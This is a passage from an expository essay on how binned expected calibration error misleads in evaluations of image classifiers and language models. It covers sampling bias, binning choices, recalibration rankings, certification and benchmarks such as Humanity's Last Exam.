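*How Flawed Is ECE?* compares the binned estimate with a smoothed one on real image classifiers. The smoothed version adds random noise to each score before computing the ECE. It adds the noise on the scale of the model's raw outputs so that the noisy scores stay between 0 and 1. The noise spreads each score over a small range, so a tiny change in the model can't make the smoothed ECE jump.

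The comparison covered three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and six on ImageNet, using 1 to 100 bins and less noise as the number of bins increased. The binned and smoothed values were nearly identical, and the binned value hardly changed with the number of bins. On the CIFAR datasets, the same network ranked as best calibrated at every setting.

This is reassuring for networks like these, but it was an easy test. If one bin and a hundred bins give nearly the same value, the errors must almost all have the same sign, at least at the resolution of those bins, so binning has little to cancel. The comparison didn't include recalibrated networks, which are more likely to have errors of both signs.

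The two estimates can agree and both be wrong. *How Flawed Is ECE?* also tests a version of the two-input model of Błasiok and colleagues, in which the true ECE is almost 0.5. The smoothed estimate stays near 0 because noise, like binning, lets neighbouring errors cancel. With an odd number of bins, the binned estimate is near 0 too.

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, measured the ECE of 117,702 small image classifiers before and after temperature scaling, using between 5 and 500 bins. Before scaling, the number of bins made fairly little difference to the ECE. After scaling, the typical ECE doubled with 100 bins and was five times as high with 500.

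Sampling bias could explain much of this rise, as with the ImageNet curve that Kumar and colleagues plotted. For a calibrated model, going from 100 to 500 bins would multiply the average estimate by about 2.2, and the measured ECE rose by a factor of about 2.5. An ECE of one percent for a recalibrated classifier therefore means little unless the number of bins and test cases is also reported.

Combining different kinds of cases can distort the figure as much as a poor choice of bins. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, studied Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options supplied by the user, such as categories for support tickets. On 1,065 test items its ECE was 0.073. But Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with more than ten options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. Computing the ECE for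 each type of question separately, then averaging in proportion to the number of items, gives 0.107. (Khan and Misri report 0.143, because they give each type equal weight, even one with only 25 items.)

Finer bins would reveal this difference only where the two types of question get different scores, because true ECE also averages over questions that share a score. The cancellation mattered in practice because the two types needed opposite corrections, and fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173.

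### Ranking models and recalibration methods

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, recalibrated a network on CIFAR-10 in eight ways and ranked the results by each of 32 versions of calibration error. Two of these versions use the absolute error of the top score and differ only in whether the bins have equal width or equal mass. Temperature scaling ranked first with equal-width bins but fifth with equal-mass bins, while recalibration by a small neural network rose from seventh to third. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

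Changing the number of bins also changed the ranking of the methods. When Nixon and colleagues varied the number from 10 to 50, the average rank correlation was 0.37 for the equal-width versions and 0.59 for the equal-mass ones. They recommend equal-mass bins partly for this reason.

These rankings have no error bars, and much of the reordering may be noise. The network had an ECE of 0.007 after histogram binning. A perfectly calibrated model with scores near 0.95 would have about the same estimated ECE on average, given 15 equal-mass bins and 10,000 cases. If several of the eight methods bring the network this close to calibration, the test set can't determine their order with any binning rule. This is good evidence that ECE rankings are unreliable near zero, but it doesn't show that the discretisation gap caused the reordering.

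Roelofs and colleagues tested whether ECE estimates lead to the right choice of recalibration method for ten image classifiers. The options were histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function. They judged each choice against the fitted curves from their bias simulations. Ordinary binned ECE led to the right choice for three of the ten classifiers, about as many as guessing would. Their own estimator, the monotonic sweep, led to the right choice for seven.

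Ten classifiers are too few to be sure of this advantage. The two estimators differed on only four of them, and although all four favoured the sweep, a result that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. The reference curves are also always increasing, which is what the sweep assumes.

Sampling bias can also systematically favour the less useful model. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the true chances of a set of events are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One forecaster states every chance correctly, and another always announces 50 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated. But with 1,000 cases and 15 equal-width bins, the first forecaster's ECE averages about 0.04 and the second's only about 0.01, because the second's cases all fall in one bin, which leaves less noise. Someone who chose by ECE would usually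 prefer the second forecaster, even though its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

Lu and colleagues also tested real networks, training one design on different subsets of CIFAR-100 and applying temperature scaling to each version. The relation between ECE and predictive quality reversed when they used 2,000 bins instead of 5. Few people would use 2,000 bins for 10,000 test images, but Lu and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues in which different bins led to opposite conclusions about which models were better calibrated.

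The proposed remedy is to square each bin's gap and weight it by the square of the bin's share of the cases. For a given event, noise then adds the same amount on average, whatever the scores or bins, so the two forecasters tie. The result is useful for comparisons, but it can't be read as a probability gap.

### Rankings that survive a change of bins

Other rankings are much more stable. Before temperature scaling, Tao and colleagues found that ECE ordered their networks much as most other measures did, including the Brier score and two that don't use bins. The exception was an equal-mass error computed separately for each category, which tended to reverse the others' order on a reduced version of ImageNet. Unscaled networks differ a lot in how overconfident they are, and a bias they all share doesn't change their order, as Berta and colleagues also observed.

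After scaling, the ranking of the models with 500 bins had almost no correlation with the ranking with 100 bins. The rankings before and after scaling were also almost uncorrelated. Someone who plans to recalibrate should therefore compare the models after recalibration, although that is also when the number of bins affects the ranking most.

The flaw is less likely to change a practical conclusion when the test set is large. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared recalibration methods for models that assign a category to every pixel of an image, and the ranking of the methods was stable with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. Each image has thousands of labelled pixels, which probably keeps the sampling noise low, although neighbouring pixels are not independent.

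Khan and Misri checked their comparison of recalibration methods under five binning rules. The values below are averages over Laya's question types, and both methods were fitted separately for each type:

| Binning rule | No recalibration | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width bins | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| 10 equal-width bins | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.073 |
| 15 equal-width bins | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.085 |
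| 20 equal-width bins | 0.156 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| 10 equal-mass bins | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.091 |

The values differ between rows, but the order of the methods is the same in all five. However, every row uses the same random division of the items into five parts, which determined which items were used to fit each correction and which to test it. When Khan and Misri repeated the process with ten different divisions and ten equal-width bins, isotonic regression averaged 0.074 and temperature scaling 0.078, which reverses their order. That difference is smaller than the variation between divisions, and both methods still clearly beat no recalibration.

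The five binning rules agreed because they all used the same predictions and outcomes, including the same chance errors. Trying several sets of bins can show whether a ranking depends on the binning, but not whether it would hold on new data.

### Certifying that an error is below a limit

In certification, sampling bias can lead someone to reject a good model, and the discretisation gap can lead them to accept a bad one. With fixed bins, a larger test set reduces only the sampling bias.

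Khan and Misri show that a perfectly calibrated model can get a high ECE on a small sample. For each type of question, they simulated the ECE that such a model would get with the same scores. The 95th percentile was 0.052 for the type with 681 items and 0.195 for the type with 25. Laya's ECE of 0.154 on those 25 items was therefore compatible with perfect calibration. A rule requiring an ECE below 0.05 would reject most calibrated models on a test that small.

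The second danger is harder to rule out. Suppose the limit on calibration error is 2 percent, and a recalibrated classifier has an estimated error of 1.3 percent with 15 equal-mass bins on a huge test set. Even if its calibration function is increasing, the discretisation gap could be up to 6.7 percentage points, so the true error could be as high as 8 percent. With 200 bins the gap is at most half a percentage point, so the same estimate would mean a true error of no more than 1.8 percent. But for a nearly calibrated model with scores near 0.9, keeping the sampling bias of 200 bins below 0.2 percentage points would take about three million test cases.

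Nobody knows how often a certificate would be wrong. None of these experiments could measure this, because the true ECE of a real classifier with continuous scores is unknown. A gap near 6.7 points would require the model to switch between overconfidence and underconfidence within many of the bins, which seems unlikely for a typical network, but certification is meant to avoid relying on that kind of judgement.

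Many users need a simpler guarantee than a low ECE. If software accepts a model's answer only when the model's confidence exceeds a cut-off, users mainly need to know the error rate among accepted answers. That is a single frequency, so they can estimate it without bins.

Khan and Misri chose cut-offs for Laya to aim for a 10 percent error rate. With one cut-off for all questions, Laya answered 6.9 percent of them and got 13.0 percent of those wrong. With a separate cut-off for each type of question, it answered 45.4 percent and got 10.3 percent of those wrong. Recalibrating and then using a single cut-off gave almost the same result, with 46.3 percent answered and 10.5 percent of those wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from treating the question types separately, which didn't require calibrated scores.

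### Stated confidences of 90, 95 and 100

Researchers often ask a language model to answer a question and then give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang did this with six models and more than 3,000 questions in *Beyond 0–100* (2026). On average over three sets of questions, the models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and the three most common made up 78 to 92 percent of each model's confidence ratings.

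Calibration error is easier to measure when predictions take only a finite set of values, as they did for DeGroot and Fienberg's forecasters. Giving each value its own bin removes the discretisation gap and makes the estimate consistent.

Ordinary bins waste this advantage. They can put several values together, and the most popular values tend to lie exactly on the bin edges. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions like this:

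| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Error in the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 400 | 384 (96%) | 6 points too low |
| 95 | 400 | 356 (89%) | 6 points too high |
| 100 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 10 points too high |

With one bin per value, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.068. With ten equal-width bins, the result depends on which bin includes the edge at 0.9. If the lower bin does, the answers at 90 stay separate from the others and the ECE is again 0.068. If the upper bin does, all the answers share a bin and the ECE is 0.020.

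Rounding can keep twenty bins from separating answers at 90% from those at 95%. If the software computes the edge at 0.95 as 19 × 0.05, double-precision arithmetic gives a number slightly above 0.95. When each bin includes its lower edge, the answers at 95% then fall into the same bin as those at 90%. Their errors cancel exactly, and the ECE is again 0.020.

Dai and Wang found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, depends on the number of bins. They describe the change between 10 and 20 bins as up to about 13 percent, but their table shows a rise of 24 percent, from 0.082 to 0.102. Another of their tables gives 0.07 for what appears to be the same measurement with 10 bins, so the exact figures are uncertain. Putting different confidence values in the same bin never raises the plug-in estimate, so if the 20 bins kept equal values together, an estimate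 with one bin per value would be at least 0.102.

The study's main question was whether a different scale would give better confidences. With 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, a scale from 0 to 20 gave a lower ECE than the usual 0 to 100 for both GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. But with ten equal-mass bins, the advantage fell from 0.028 to 0.003 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.033 to 0.003 for Llama 4 Maverick. On 1,000 questions, a difference of 0.003 is too small to mean much.

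Equal-mass bins are not a reliable check here either. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on about 41 percent of the MMLU questions, too many to fit in one of ten equal-size bins. The software has to either split identical scores between bins or make the bins unequal, and Dai and Wang don't say which theirs did. Using one bin per confidence value would have avoided the problem. Their main case for the 0-to-20 scale rests on a measure of how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not on ECE.

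An empty bin adds nothing to the sum, so it doesn't affect the estimate, although Dai and Wang partly blame the unreliable estimates on bins that are empty or nearly so. Even when a model uses very few confidence values, its ECE can be easy to determine. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of the questions and was right on 79 percent of those. That one value contributes 0.68 × 0.21, or about 0.14, to an average ECE of 0.15.

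Giving each rarely used confidence value its own bin adds sampling bias. Suppose a calibrated model gives 830 of its 1,000 answers one of three common confidences near 90, and spreads the other 170 over twenty values near 70. With one bin per value, its estimated ECE averages about 0.033, and the 170 rare answers account for 0.021 of that. Putting all the rare values in a single bin reduces their contribution to about 0.005. The single bin can hide only errors that cancel among the 170 answers.

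## Why has the binned metric stayed in use?

The most likely reasons binned calibration error has stayed in use are that it is easy to compute and explain and that researchers haven't agreed on a replacement. Few researchers have said why they report it, so much of this explanation is inference. A single bin is easy to interpret, but the total is harder because it depends on choices that published figures often leave out.

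### The calibration error in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, from mathematics to the humanities. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports each language model's calibration error as well as its accuracy. *Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Scale Labs' live leaderboard, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives a calibration error for 53 of its 55 entries. The top model has an accuracy of 54.8 percent and a calibration error of 39, while the second has an accuracy of 46.5 percent and a calibration error of 20.

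The model states a confidence between 0 and 100 percent with each answer. A second language model extracts and judges the answer, and a script then computes a binned root-mean-square error. Scale Labs took this script from an earlier paper and kept its default settings, but the leaderboard doesn't give the number or type of bins. The earlier paper, *PixMix* (2021), calls its method adaptive binning, which means the bin boundaries depend on the data. *AugMix* (2019), by the same first author, sorts the predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each bin. If the script still does this, 2,500 answers fill 25 bins.

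Because every bin holds 100 answers, a longer exam would add bins without reducing the sampling bias, and a perfectly calibrated model could get an error of about 5 points however many questions it answered. This bias hardly matters for errors as large as those on the leaderboard, since removing the largest possible bias would lower an error of 39 points to 38.7 and one of 20 points to 19.4. The discretisation gap is probably small too, because language models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which leaves only one or two different confidences in most bins.

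A discrepancy in some published figures is larger than either effect. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, give these results for the exam:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Difference | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34.7 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 58.9 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 82.6 | 80 |
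| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85.0 | 83 |

A root-mean-square calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, however the answers are binned. All four reported errors are smaller, and rounding can explain only the one for o3. Han and colleagues also report an error of 36 for o3 with random confidences from 0 to 100, but it should be about 41. Leaving out the most confident 5 to 7 percent of answers would roughly account for both discrepancies, so the script may skip its last bin, although they don't mention this.

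The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, includes the exam in its evaluation library and reports the same two measures. According to the library's page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the set has 3,000 questions instead of 2,500, and the judge records a confidence of 100 when a response doesn't state one. Two evaluators can therefore get different calibration errors for the same model even if they use the same bins.

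### Software defaults

Kumar's own library still offers the plug-in estimate. In its latest release, from November 2022, the main function uses the debiased method, but `get_ece` computes ECE as Guo and colleagues did. Kumar describes such estimates as older and less accurate, and recommends another function for the same quantity. But someone who wants to reproduce a published ECE will probably look for a function with "ECE" in its name.

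A newer R package, *Calibration of Binary and Multiclass Probabilities* (Marinho, 2026), cites Kumar, Liang and Ma and implements their debiased estimate, but its `ece` function defaults to the plug-in estimate with ten equal-width bins. Users who turn on the correction must also switch from the absolute to the squared error. The package's reliability diagrams show the ECE in the subtitle by default.

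Marinho writes in the manual that an ECE of zero shows that the sample averages match in these bins, "not full population calibration". The manual also repeats the warning by Sun and colleagues about bootstrap intervals.

Potato's *judge calibration* tool, which checks a language model's labels against human ones, also uses ten bins in its example configuration, where people label 200 items. With that many items and ten equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 would get an ECE of about 0.07 on average.

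### What a bin tells the reader

The documentation of Kumar's library introduces calibration with a medical example from a 2015 study. A model gave many patients about a 20 percent chance of testicular cancer, but about 40 percent of them had it. The example covers only one bin, but it shows what is wrong with the model and why it matters. A doctor can understand it without knowing statistics, and a hospital can check it by counting patients.

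The total is in the same units. Berta and colleagues call the absolute calibration error "directly interpretable" as the average probability mass by which a model is wrong. With bins, a reader can also see where that average comes from. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 60% | 200 | 61% | 1 point | 0.002 |
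| About 80% | 500 | 71% | 9 points | 0.045 |
| About 90% | 300 | 88% | 2 points | 0.006 |

The ECE is 0.053, and 85 percent of it comes from the middle row. The 71 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 9-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A reliability diagram plots the same three rows, and the ECE is their average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the ECE as the area between the curve and the diagonal, which is correct only if the scores are spread evenly.

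The strongest argument for keeping the binned metric holds even if binned error approximates true ECE poorly. Binned error is exactly the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups that the bins define, and with fixed bins the plug-in estimate is consistent for it. If a company sends every answer with a confidence between 75 and 85 percent to the same human reviewer, it needs to know how often answers in that group are right, and differences within the group don't affect that decision.

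A kernel metric is harder to interpret because its value also depends on the bandwidth and on how the model's scores are distributed. Marinho's package includes one called the maximum mean calibration error, which is the square root of a kernel calibration error. Suppose a model is overconfident by 5 points at every score. On a large test set, the package's default settings give 0.05 if all the scores are equal, but about 0.029 if they are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1. Halving the bandwidth lowers the second value to 0.022.

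Cumulative scores are easier to explain. Computing one means sorting the cases by score, keeping a running total of outcome minus score, and dividing the total's largest distance from zero by the number of cases. For Pavlovic's nine pictures, the three lowest scores add up to 1.72 expected right answers, but only one of the three answers is right. This shortfall of 0.72 is the total's largest distance from zero, and dividing it by nine gives 0.08.

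Ciosek and colleagues call the cumulative score "not intuitively interpretable", which seems too harsh. The 0.08 means that among the pictures scoring 0.63 or less, the shortfall in right answers equals 8 percent of all the pictures. But the cumulative score can be smaller than the average gap. If a model's scores are 0.05 too low for the lower-scoring half of its cases and 0.05 too high for the other half, the average gap is 0.05 but the cumulative score is only 0.025.

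### What a low total doesn't show

A number that is easy to describe can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In the table above, 71 percent of the 500 answers given with about 80 percent confidence were right. Suppose half of them had a confidence of 76 percent and half had 84 percent, and that 90 percent of the first half and 52 percent of the second half were right. The row would still be accurate, with an average confidence of 80 percent and a gap of 9 points. But the stated confidences would be off by 23 points on average, and someone who relied on the answers given with 84 percent confidence would be wrong almost half the time.

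The total is even harder to interpret if the reader doesn't know how it was computed, because different definitions of ECE can give different values even without noise or cancellation. Suppose a classifier chooses among ten categories, each equally common. It always gives its top answer a probability of 0.9, divides the rest evenly, and is right 80 percent of the time, with its mistakes also spread evenly. Guo and colleagues' ECE, which considers only the top answer, is 0.10. Marinho's package by default computes the error for each category separately and then averages, which gives 0.02. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, define ECE as the sum over the categories, which gives 0.20.

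In theoretical work, "ECE" can also mean the true expected calibration error, as it does in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), so a theorem about ECE may not apply to the binned estimate in an evaluation table.

Manokhin and Grønhaug report that many authors criticise ECE as "uninterpretable, inconsistent, and noncomprehensive". The problems they then describe are its bias and its dependence on the binning scheme. These are good reasons to distrust the total, but they don't make the statement about a single bin harder to understand.

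Manokhin and Grønhaug include ECE among their measures, but in the charts in their main results they rank the 21 classifiers by log-loss, by Brier score and by a modification of ECE called the Estimated Calibration Index. The index divides each bin's gap by the largest gap possible at that score, then subtracts the result from 1. A 10-point gap therefore gives 0.80 at a score of 0.5 and 0.89 at a score of 0.9. The index still depends on bins, and its value is no longer a gap in probability.

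By that index, the best classifier on average was one that always predicts the overall frequency of the event. Manokhin and Grønhaug count this result against measures based on ECE, but such a classifier is calibrated, as is a forecaster who gives a town's average chance of rain every morning.

A low calibration error on one test is also weak evidence of a low error on another. On GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems, OpenAI's o1 gave an average confidence of 100 percent and got 96.4 percent right, for a calibration error of 4. On Humanity's Last Exam it was almost as confident, but its accuracy was 8 percent and its error was 83. Han and colleagues note that on an exam where most models do badly, a model can reduce its error by stating lower confidences. They found that o3's error of 34 was not significantly better than the 36 from random confidences. On GSM8k, asking o3 to explain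 its confidence cut its error from 24 to 9. Any accurate estimate of calibration error would vary in these ways, so replacing the bins would not solve the problem.

### Simplicity, comparability and habit

There is little direct evidence of why researchers still use the binned metric. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes ECE as easy to compute and visualise. Pavlovic cites six papers from 2023 and 2024 as examples of its continued use despite its known weaknesses, but doesn't say why they use it. Marinho's manual gives "reproducing the historical behaviour" as the reason for using equal-width bins by default, presumably meaning the behaviour of earlier versions of the package.

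Simplicity is only part of the reason the binned metric has stayed in use. It gives binning an advantage over some kernel scores, such as the one in Marinho's package, which compares every pair of cases. For 50,000 images, that would require a matrix of 2.5 billion numbers, or about 20 gigabytes. But debiasing adds only one subtraction per bin, and free software for it has existed since 2019, so the debiased estimate should have become more common if simplicity were the main reason. One obstacle may be that the exact correction exists only for the squared error. Researchers who adopt it must give up the average gap that makes ECE easy to explain, and sometimes report a negative estimate.

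Ease of interpretation doesn't fully explain current practice either. Humanity's Last Exam uses the root-mean-square error, which can be larger than the average gap between the bins' confidence and accuracy. A value of 39 therefore doesn't mean that the stated confidences are wrong by 39 points on average. The reuse of an existing script explains this choice better than a preference for the metric that is easiest to interpret.

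Reusing the script makes scores on the leaderboard easier to compare, because most of the models have answered the same questions and gone through the same calculation. Comparisons between papers are less reliable, because sampling bias depends on the number of cases as well as the bins, so a researcher has to match both. Someone who switches to a new estimator must either recompute the old results, which requires the original predictions, or report both numbers. The extra work probably discourages change, although none of these papers measures its effect.

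Researchers also haven't agreed on what should replace the binned estimate. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* argues that practitioners should probably adopt cumulative methods as the standard, though it acknowledges that these are "currently unconventional". Berta and colleagues recommend V-ECE, Roelofs and colleagues recommend the monotonic sweep, and Kumar's library uses debiased bins. Some of these methods estimate the same quantity more accurately, while others measure something different, so researchers would first have to agree on what they want to measure. They may also see little need to switch, since changing the bins often doesn't change the ranking of models that have not been recalibrated.
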